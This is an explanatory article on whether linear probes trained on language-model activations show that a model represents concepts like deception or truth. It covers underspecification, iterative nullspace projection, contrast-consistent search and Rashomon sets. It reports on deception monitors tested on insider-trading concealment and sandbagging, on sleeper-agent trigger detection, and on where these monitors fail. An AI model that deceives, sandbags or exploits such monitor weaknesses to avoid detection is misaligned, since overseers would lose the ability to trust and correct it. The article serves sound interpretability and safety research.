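# Many equally accurate detectors, and what they imply about claims that a model represents a concept

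## What does a detector trained on a model's activations show?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record while the model runs. A probe, or detector, is a small classifier trained on these recordings to tell two kinds of text or behaviour apart, such as honest and deceptive answers. Probes take little compute to run and often work well. However, many probes, pointing in very different directions, can sort the same data about equally well. This is a case of underspecification, in which the available data fit several predictors equally well even though those predictors behave differently on other data. It is a problem for the conclusion, which researchers have drawn from the success of probes, that the model itself represents the concept, or "has a deception feature".

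### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B has 32. For each token, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its own values to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list at one layer and one token. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is a vector in that space.

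The activation at a token depends on that token and all the text before it. The same word can therefore produce different activations after different instructions, and a probe can detect those differences.

A linear probe converts an activation *h* into a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a direction, with one weight for each number in *h*. The product *w* · *h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and *b* is a constant that shifts all scores up or down. A score above a chosen threshold counts as "deceptive". To train the probe, a researcher collects texts with known labels, records the activations at one layer, and computes the *w* and *b* that best reproduce the labels. Training the probe does not change the language model. Since an answer has many tokens, the researcher must also choose whether to score only the last token or average the scores of all tokens.

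There are three common ways to get *w*. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The mean difference method sets *w* to the average activation of the deceptive examples minus that of the honest ones, *μ*₁ − *μ*₀. Fisher's discriminant multiplies this difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, *w* = *Σ*⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀), which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

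The mean difference and logistic regression can give different directions on the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how models encode true and false statements, describes a hypothetical case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it. The mean difference recovers the truth direction, while logistic regression tilts away from it to cancel interference from the unrelated feature. The tilted boundary classifies fresh data of the same kind more accurately, even though its direction is no longer the one assumed to carry truth.

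### A deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built one of the best-known probes of this type in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how the probe was trained on data that contain no lies. One prompt tells the model, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and a matching prompt asks for a deceptive person instead. After both prompts, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert the same true statement as the model's answer, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. They discard the last five tokens, so that at the tokens they keep ("The blue whale is the") the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. They then train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which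 instruction preceded the statement. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe uses activations from layer 22.

The probe is applied to identical words in both classes, so it cannot tell them apart by vocabulary. But the classes are labeled by which instruction the prompt contained, so training the probe shows only that the two instructions produce different activations over the same words. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this difference as an intent to deceive, a hypothesis that needs testing on cases where a model does deceive.

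Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran such tests. In some, the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. Another set, Roleplaying, has 371 scenarios in which a character has a motive to lie. In one, a student who has put off an assignment asks the teacher for an extension. The student admits to procrastinating in the honest reply and makes up a grandmother's surgery in the deceptive one.

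The usual measure of success in these tests is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1.0. On the insider trading and sandbagging data the probe scored above 0.96, and on Roleplaying it scored 0.964. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a textbook formula that makes such figures easier to picture. If the scores within each class follow a bell curve, then

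AUROC = *Φ*(*s*/√2)

where *s* is the gap between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations within a class, and *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations. Fisher's discriminant is the direction that makes *s* as large as possible.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it easy to compare probes whose scores run on different scales. But probes that are equally accurate by this measure can still differ in how many cases they catch at a given false-alarm rate. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained several probes to recognise prompts about high-stakes situations. Two of them reached nearly the same AUROC, 0.962 and 0.968. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the first caught 40%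 of the high-stakes prompts and the second caught 68%.

The known weakness of the Goldowsky-Dill probe is that it sometimes gives high scores to entirely honest answers. When Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt it on Google's Gemma 2 9B, it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer that a model playing a Boeing spokesperson gave to a customer's question about software faults in the 737 MAX. On one part of MASK, a benchmark of whether models stay truthful under pressure to lie, the rebuilt probe had an AUROC of 0.374. That is worse than guessing, since the honest answer outscored the deceptive one in roughly 63 pairs out of 100. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind claims of human-like misconduct in models, tested the original probes on honest material that only resembles deception, such as open sarcasm, a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs, or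 the translation of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged this material too.

### Training-like and changed data

Researchers normally test a probe on labelled data held out from training. A linear probe has thousands of adjustable weights, and when the dimensions outnumber the training examples, some *w* will generally fit any labelling of those examples, even a random one. A good fit to the training set is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found a regularity. Success on held-out examples shows that it has found one, but not which one, because those examples come from the same source as the training examples and share their quirks.

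A harder test is to run the detectors on different data. Bajwa and Poesio followed the Goldowsky-Dill recipe on Llama-3.1-8B to build five deception probes. They computed *w* by mean difference or logistic regression and combined tokens in several ways, including one that learns a weight for each token. They tested the probes on held-out facts of the same kind as the training data, on Roleplaying, and on AI Liar, a set of 54 examples. In AI Liar, as in the training data, honest and deceptive cases share the same answer text and differ only in the prompt.

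| Probe (AUROC, from Bajwa and Poesio) | Held-out facts | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Mean difference, all tokens averaged | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, all tokens averaged | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression, learned token weights | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

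Three probes score perfectly on held-out facts, so those scores can't be used to choose among them. Held-out scores can also favor a probe that does worse on other data. Among the last-token probes, logistic regression scores higher than the mean difference on held-out facts (0.996 to 0.948) but clearly lower on both other sets. All five probes do poorly on Roleplaying, where the original probe reached 0.964 on a model almost nine times the size. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most likely explanation, though they did not run their own pipeline on the larger model.

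### From a working probe to a feature

According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, a good AUROC shows only that the property is decodable from the activations. For a linear probe, this means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property. The model may not use this information, because activations can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, explains that researchers train the probe after the model and on a different task, so the probe's performance may be unrelated to how the model produces its output.

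The inference is weaker still when the probe is more flexible. Some researchers replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can combine numbers in ways a sum cannot. For example, a model's activations might record in one place whether a statement is true and in another whether the answer affirms or denies it. A lie would then be an answer that affirms a false statement or denies a true one. No weighted sum of those two records separates lies from honest answers, but a small network can learn to compare them. Its success would show that the activations contain both pieces of information and that the probe can compare them, but not whether the model ever does. A linear probe can compute less on its own, so its success is stronger evidence that the model represents the concept. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues advise researchers to prefer simple probes and to check them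 against control tasks, in which the labels are random.

Many claims about models go further than decodability. In the usual argument, a researcher finds a linear probe that separates honest from deceptive answers on new examples, takes the probe's direction to be the model's encoding of deception, and concludes that the model has a deception feature. That phrase can mean anything from the information being present to the model using it to produce its answers. Marks and Tegmark describe an early version of the argument, in which successful linear probes for truthfulness suggested a "truth direction" inside the model. Besides measuring accuracy, they tested whether probes carried over between datasets and whether altering the activations changed the model's answers before concluding that large models "linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements".

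The step from "this direction separates the examples" to "this direction is the feature" would be safer if only one direction did the separating. To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ · *w*₂ / (‖*w*₁‖ ‖*w*₂‖)

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, unlike random directions in a plane. According to *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. For *d* = 4,096 that is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. A cosine of 0.3 would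 be far beyond chance, yet the angle would still be more than 70 degrees.

Two orthogonal directions can measure related things. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the deceptive examples cluster tightly around (1, 1) and the honest ones around (−1, −1). A probe with *w* = (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate, and a probe with *w* = (0, 1) uses only the second. The cosine between them is 0, yet each classifies every example correctly. The diagonal (1, 1), which is the direction of the mean difference, does too, so accuracy on these data can't show that it is the real feature.

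Something similar may happen in real models. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector's direction came from a generic contrast between activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. Although the detector's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, it picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that activations for inputs with and without the trigger lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

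Suppose someone trains a second deception probe that is nearly orthogonal to the first and just as accurate on every available test. Any argument from accuracy that the first direction is the model's deception feature applies equally to the second. If the model has only one such feature, the argument is wrong about at least one of the directions, and we can't determine which from the test scores.

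## How many different detectors fit equally well?

A simple way to look for a second detector is to delete the first one's direction from the activations and train again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. They wanted to remove information such as a person's gender from word and text representations so that later classifiers could not use it. Other researchers have since used INLP to count the directions that carry a concept.

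### Iterative nullspace projection

For a concept with two classes, INLP works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations and scale its direction to length 1. Call the result *ŵ*.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along that direction: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*. The first probe now gives every example the same score and is useless.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations.
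4. Repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the more common class.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each direction found this way is orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

The number of rounds depends on how the researcher fits the probes, as well as on the data. In the earlier two-dimensional example, deceptive examples lie around (1, 1) and honest ones around (−1, −1). If the first probe is (1, 0), removing that direction leaves clusters around (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a second probe separates perfectly. If the first probe is the diagonal (1, 1), removing it centers both clusters on the origin, and INLP stops after one round.

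Ravfogel and colleagues found something similar for gender. They labelled words in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, as male- or female-leaning by their position along the line from "she" to "he", so one direction was enough to reproduce the labels. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 54.4% after 10 rounds of INLP and to 49.3% after 35. For biographies encoded by the language model BERT, they ran 300 rounds. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the "gender subspace". But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the class averages, removes gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. So even when INLP runs for many rounds, one direction may hold nearly everything a linear probe can use.

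A round may remove no part of the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the first round deletes a feature needed for some other task and leaves the concept's feature untouched.

Still, a good second probe is often easy to find with INLP. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran it on small networks trained on tasks with exactly known answers, such as tracking whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang stopped after removing 100 of the activations' 128 dimensions. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and network type, new probes still beat chance at that point in at least some runs. In one of these combinations, new probes still averaged 86% accuracy, compared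 with 50% for guessing.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, did one round of the same procedure on Llama-3.1-8B, with separate probes for 55 kinds of harmful request, from racial hate to employment scams. The second probes were also highly accurate, but there were only ten harmful prompts of each kind, too few to measure small differences in accuracy between the first and second probes.

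### Twenty directions for truth

The best-known demonstration on language models involves contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that trains probes without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features in a model would obey.

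CCS takes a set of yes-no questions and writes out each one twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It records the activations for both versions and subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the answer word. The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and training minimises the average over all questions of

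[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The formula doesn't determine which answer is true, so a probe that gets every question backwards has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues therefore computed accuracy with the probe's answers as given and with them reversed, and kept the higher figure.

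Collin Burns also proposed a hypothesis about how many candidates would remain. If a model represents only a few features that behave like truth, a few bits of extra information should be enough to identify its actual beliefs. In 2023 Fabien Roger published directly relevant experiments on two of the models from the original work: UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, trained only to predict the next token. For each model, he kept only the datasets on which an ordinary labelled probe reached at least 90% accuracy, and he repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

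Nora Belrose suggested the main experiment, recursive CCS, which follows the pattern of INLP. Roger trained CCS probes for 20 rounds, constraining each new probe's direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly, especially on UnifiedQA, so the first direction CCS found was one of at least 20 good ones. With all of UnifiedQA's datasets combined, removing that first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

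Repeating the training would not have revealed this, and could easily have led a researcher to think the direction was unique. When Roger ran ordinary CCS from different random starting points, it settled on roughly the same direction each time, at least on datasets where it was accurate. In the 1,024 dimensions of UnifiedQA's activations, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so even a cosine of 0.4 between the directions from two runs is strong agreement.

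Roger also tested untrained probes and found that random directions averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, so 50% is the wrong baseline for CCS. Part of that 75% comes from the scoring rule, since a probe that is right 25% of the time counts as 75% accurate once its answers are swapped. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth, and doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets.

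The probes were accurate without having the logical consistency that was supposed to mark them as representing truth. A probe that ignores the question and always answers 0.4 has a CCS loss of 0.2, and the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on held-out questions. They were overconfident and often gave a statement and its negation the same verdict, yet averaging the two answers usually still gave the right one. On GPT-J's last layer, adding "That's right!" to the end of the text also made CCS much less accurate, but it did not affect logistic regression trained with labels.

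In another experiment, Roger removed the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. The accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%, which follows largely from the geometry of averages. Although 20 different directions could each distinguish true statements from false ones, removing one suitably chosen direction disabled all linear probes.

Roger and Burns drew different conclusions. Roger thought finding the direction for the model's beliefs would take much more than a few bits of information. Choosing one of 20 probes takes fewer than five bits, but Roger reported that sums of the probes often work as well, based on earlier experiments not included in the write-up. If each probe can be used or left out, there are 2²⁰ possible sums (more than a million), and choosing one takes 20 bits.

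Burns answered that the original work had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction, and that the important question was how many of the directions were functionally different. If all 20 probes sort statements into the same two groups, they are equivalent for learning which statements the model represents as true. Burns's best guess was that true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, and many boundaries fit between two such clusters in a high-dimensional space. Burns took the mean-difference experiment as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature.

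The accuracy figures are compatible with both views. A probe that is right 92% of the time and another that is right 91% of the time could disagree on as few as 1% of the questions, if they make nearly the same mistakes, or as many as 17%, if they never make the same one. In the first case, Burns is right that the choice of probe hardly matters. In the second, the choice changes the conclusion about what the model believes on 17% of the questions. Finding out which case holds would require comparing the probes' answers question by question.

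### Up to a hundred directions for deception

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied INLP to deception in six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Four were from the Qwen 2.5 family, and two were DeepSeek models tuned for step-by-step reasoning. The paper reports "multitudes of linear directions that encode deception", with 20 in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B.

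Boxo and colleagues kept fitting probes until accuracy fell to chance, so the hundred deception detectors they counted are not interchangeable. In the larger models, the first probe reached 70% to 80% accuracy, or more than 90% in the DeepSeek 7B model, and the last was close to chance. To count nearly equal detectors, they would have had to stop once accuracy had dropped by a small fixed amount, such as one percentage point. Probes on the larger models also tend to start from a higher accuracy and have more dimensions to draw on. Either could produce a longer series of probes without the model having more ways of representing deception.

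The paper does not report how many examples the probes used, or whether the INLP accuracies come from held-out examples. It gives a figure of 400 arguments per model, but for a check on whether the models followed instructions. The accuracies probably do come from held-out examples. With 400 examples in thousands of dimensions, removing 100 directions would still leave more dimensions than examples, so accuracy on the training set could have stayed near 100% well past the hundredth round. But if the held-out set were a fifth of 400, or 80 examples, a probe guessing at random would score between 39% and 61% about 19 times in 20, so it would be hard to tell in which round accuracy reached chance.

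The experiment also tested only a limited kind of "deception". Boxo and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, reduced each to a right and a wrong option, and told the model to write a persuasive argument for one of them. In both cases, the prompt allowed the model to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy. Arguments for the wrong option counted as deceptive, even if the model couldn't identify which option was wrong. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. They counted directions that help to distinguish arguments for wrong answers from arguments for right ones, and most of these directions were less accurate than the first.

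### Different fitting methods and different samples

Researchers also find different directions without any removal, when they fit the same data in more than one way. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between two instructions. For example, the developer's system prompt might ask for an answer in JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain prose. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token before the model began its answer and trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. On Llama-3.1-8B they used 5,000 examples, half from each outcome.

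They fitted probes using mean difference, logistic regression and Fisher's discriminant, and did the same on two other models. As a baseline, they trained a classifier without activations, using only which conflict the prompt contained, how each instruction was worded, and which side had which instruction. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) at each method's best layer.

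| Model | No activations | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Fisher's discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The directions were far from parallel. On Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute cosine, averaged over layers, was 0.022 between the mean difference and Fisher's discriminant, 0.069 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between logistic regression and Fisher's discriminant. Two random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012, so the first pair was only slightly more aligned than chance.

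The table shows that these probes differ in accuracy, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe them as equally accurate probes that point in different directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mean difference is wrong on 19% of cases and Fisher's discriminant on 3%. The mean difference barely improves on the classifier that uses no activations, and on Qwen it does slightly worse. On Llama, the mean difference peaks at layer 14, logistic regression at layer 20 and Fisher's discriminant at layer 26. Logistic regression and Fisher's discriminant provide better evidence for multiplicity, because both clearly beat the baseline on all three models and their directions on Llama are typically more than 70 degrees apart. But their error rates on Llama are 8% and 3%, so they count as equally accurate only if we tolerate a five-point gap.

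Changing the training sample affects the direction less than changing the fitting method. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024; ICLR 2025), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues warn that the direction for a concept "can vary significantly" with the data and the training process. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fitted a concept such as "bird" and 5,000 that did not. They then trained 1,000 logistic regressions, each on a random sample of 1,000 descriptions of each kind. The resulting directions had cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9 with one another, or angles of roughly 26 to 37 degrees. They do vary, but much less than the directions from Balp-Straffon and colleagues' different fitting methods, which were nearly at right angles. Zhao and colleagues also sampled new directions at random from the middle of the distribution of trained ones. These usually classified the descriptions at least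 as well as the trained directions, without any training of their own.

More data should reduce this kind of variation. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that when a direction is computed by contrasting examples of a concept with *N* randomly chosen examples, its variance falls roughly as 1/*N*. A larger sample makes each method's result more stable, but it doesn't make the mean difference and Fisher's discriminant converge on the same direction, because the two formulas differ even when the averages and covariances are known exactly. A probe orthogonal to the best one can also still be almost as good.

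### What the numbers count

These experiments measure different things, and a large number of one can go with a small number of another. INLP run down to chance counts orthogonal directions that carry some usable information. Claims about equally good detectors concern the near-optimal set, meaning all the detectors whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) writes it as

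*S*ε(*h*₀) = { *h* ∈ *H* : *R*(*h*) < *R*(*h*₀) + *ε* }

where *H* is the type of detector under consideration, such as all linear probes, *R* is the average loss on the data, *h*₀ is the reference detector (here the best one) and *ε* is the tolerance. A hundred orthogonal directions could all beat chance while only one of them, the first, belonged to this set.

Conversely, a large near-optimal set can contain few orthogonal probes. In the two-dimensional example, every direction within almost 90 degrees of the diagonal separates the classes perfectly. That is nearly half of all directions, but at most two of them can be orthogonal to each other. The number of orthogonal probes is therefore a poor measure of how large the near-optimal set is.

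Neither count measures how often the detectors disagree about particular cases, which is what Burns wanted to know. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* uses the term predictive multiplicity when some detector in the near-optimal set classifies at least one input differently from the reference detector. In the example, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree on every point in the two clusters, but the first classifies a new activation at (1, −1) as deceptive and the second classifies it as honest.

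Deception probes fitted to the same examples can perform very differently on new data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the Roleplaying scenarios. A probe that used the full activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes limited to about 15 of the main axes along which the Roleplaying activations vary, chosen separately for each test, scored 0.929 and 0.832. Yoo and Skapars chose these axes using labels from the new data, so the scores are upper limits on what a careful choice could achieve. When they instead chose the axes that the original probe weighted most heavily, the new probe did about as badly.

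## What does statistics say about many models that fit equally well?

Statisticians described this problem before anyone trained probes on language models. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where different equations predict the same data with about the same error. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses give a court very different accounts of the same violent incident.

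Breiman's main example is a regression with 30 candidate variables, from which an analyst wants the best equation that uses five. There are about 140,000 such equations, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three equations as an illustration. Two of them share only one variable, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other, and the third shares none with either. Each would lead the analyst to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

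More flexible models behave the same way. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, the same method could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions, all about equally accurate.

Breiman criticised statisticians who assumed that a certain kind of equation had generated their data, fitted it, and interpreted its weights as facts about the world. He wrote that such conclusions are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect implies these statisticians could not determine which model had generated the data. Breiman's partial remedy was to average many competing models, which often improves accuracy and makes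 the result more stable. But averaging equations that rely on different variables doesn't show which variables were involved in generating the data.

### The near-optimal set

Later researchers made the idea precise by studying the set of all models whose loss is within a tolerance *ε* of the lowest, called the near-optimal set or Rashomon set. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model will do best in use. That tolerance can be quite wide for probes tested on small samples. If a probe classifies 90% of 200 held-out examples correctly, the standard error is about two percentage points, so another probe that scores 88% on a similar test may well be better.

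Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed that analysts report how important a variable is across the whole set. To measure how much one model relies on a variable, they scramble that variable, so that each example gets its value from some other example, and compare the losses:

reliance = (loss with the variable scrambled) / (loss with the variable intact)

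A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. Fisher and colleagues then find the lowest and highest reliance of any model in the near-optimal set. According to *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), a variable is important to every good model if its lowest value is large, and unimportant to all of them if its highest value is small. If the range is wide, some good models depend on the variable and others don't need it.

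The same reasoning applies to the earlier example with deceptive activations around (1, 1) and honest ones around (−1, −1). Scrambling the second coordinate doesn't affect the probe (1, 0) but reduces the probe (0, 1) to chance accuracy, so the data don't show that either coordinate is essential. Scrambling both coordinates together reduces every good probe to chance accuracy. The claim that the two coordinates jointly carry the information therefore holds for the whole near-optimal set, although no claim about a single direction does.

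These ranges are estimates, so a range calculated from one sample may not hold for another. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that the importance measures then in use were unstable even when researchers computed them over the near-optimal set.

### How much can equally accurate models disagree?

Two models can rely on different variables and still classify every example the same way. Marx and colleagues wanted to know how often equally good models reach conflicting decisions. They compare a baseline classifier *h*₀ with the other classifiers in its near-optimal set *S*, using two measures:

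ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σₖ max over *h* in *S* of 1[*h*(*x*ₖ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ₖ)]

discrepancy = max over *h* in *S* of (1/*n*) Σₖ 1[*h*(*x*ₖ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ₖ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two classifiers disagree on example *x*ₖ and 0 when they agree. Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one good classifier disagrees with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single good classifier disagrees with the baseline.

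Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 points in four equal groups. Their example has the same structure as the earlier case in which the activations record separately whether a statement is true and whether the answer affirms it. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four groups correctly, and four different probes reach that limit:

| Statement and answer | Correct label | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C | Probe D |
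|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, denied | Honest | Honest | Honest | Honest | Lie |
| False, affirmed | Lie | Lie | Lie | Honest | Lie |
| True, denied | Lie | Lie | Honest | Lie | Lie |
| True, affirmed | Honest | Lie | Honest | Honest | Honest |

All four probes are 75% accurate. Any two disagree on half the cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Every case changes label under at least one of the alternatives, so ambiguity is 100%. The probes would remain equally accurate on more data of the same kind, but the choice between them matters because probe C misses every false claim, while probe A wrongly flags everyone who affirms something true.

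This much disagreement is possible only because the probes make many errors. Marx and colleagues prove that

discrepancy ≤ 2*R*(*h*₀) + *ε*

where *R*(*h*₀) is the baseline's error rate. With an error rate of 8% and a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is 17%, which is the figure given earlier for truth probes that are 92% and 91% accurate. With an error rate of 1% and the same tolerance, it is 3%. Nearly perfect detectors must therefore agree on nearly all the examples used to compare them, and any large disagreement between them has to appear on other data.

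On a widely used data set about criminal re-offending, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted it on more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the nearly best classifiers one used. They used an optimisation method that searches all linear classifiers. Comparing a handful of trained models would miss some of the competitors, so a researcher who compares five probes gets only a lower bound on how many predictions depend on the choice of probe.

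Probes produce scores, and a score can change a lot without crossing a threshold. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both measures to predicted probabilities by counting an example when a competing model changes the example's predicted probability by at least a chosen amount. If a system abstained on every such example, ambiguity would be the share of examples it left undecided.

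### How large is the set?

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon ratio as the fraction of models in a class that are near-optimal. The paper estimates this ratio for decision trees up to seven levels deep on 38 data sets, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The ratios it calls large are around 10⁻³⁷ percent, or one tree in 10³⁹. A randomly chosen tree is almost never near-optimal, but the class is so large that even this tiny fraction can contain many trees.

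On the data sets with the largest ratios, five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, had training accuracies within about five percentage points of one another. Semenova and colleagues suggest that when different methods perform similarly, a large set of near-optimal models may be the reason. They see this mostly as an advantage, because a large set is more likely to contain a simple model that is also accurate. A large set therefore helps someone who needs a good detector, but it makes drawing conclusions from the particular detector a method returns harder.

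Counting models by their weights can exaggerate how varied they are. Semenova and colleagues give the example of a model that includes a person's age in both years and days. Weight can move from one to the other without changing any prediction. They therefore define a second ratio, which treats models as the same if they make the same predictions on the data. Burns made a similar point about truth probes when he asked how many of the 20 directions were functionally different.

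### The near-optimal set of a linear probe

For a linear probe with squared loss, the near-optimal set has an exact shape. Take *n* activations *h*ₖ, half deceptive and half honest, and subtract their average. Give the deceptive ones the label *y*ₖ = 1 and the honest ones *y*ₖ = −1. Ridge regression chooses the direction *w* that minimises

*L*(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σₖ (*w* · *h*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and *λ* sets its strength. Call the minimising direction *ŵ*, and let *Σ* be the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes together. The loss is quadratic and its slope is zero at *ŵ*, so moving from *ŵ* to any other *w* raises it by exactly

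*L*(*w*) − *L*(*ŵ*) = (*w* − *ŵ*)ᵀ(*Σ* + *λI*)(*w* − *ŵ*)

where *I* is the identity matrix. The near-optimal set therefore consists of every *w* with

(*w* − *ŵ*)ᵀ(*Σ* + *λI*)(*w* − *ŵ*) ≤ *ε*

This is an ellipsoid centred on *ŵ*, as Semenova and colleagues prove for a version of the loss that adds up the squared errors instead of averaging them. Its axes are the principal axes of the activations. If *s*ᵢ is the variance of the activations along axis *i*, the ellipsoid extends from its centre along that axis by

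√(*ε* / (*s*ᵢ + *λ*))

The data constrain a probe least along the axes where the activations barely vary. Suppose *ε* = 0.01 and *λ* = 0.0001. The weight can move by about √(0.01/1.0001), or 0.1, along an axis with variance 1 before the probe leaves the set. It can move by √(0.01/0.0001), or 10, along an axis with variance 0.

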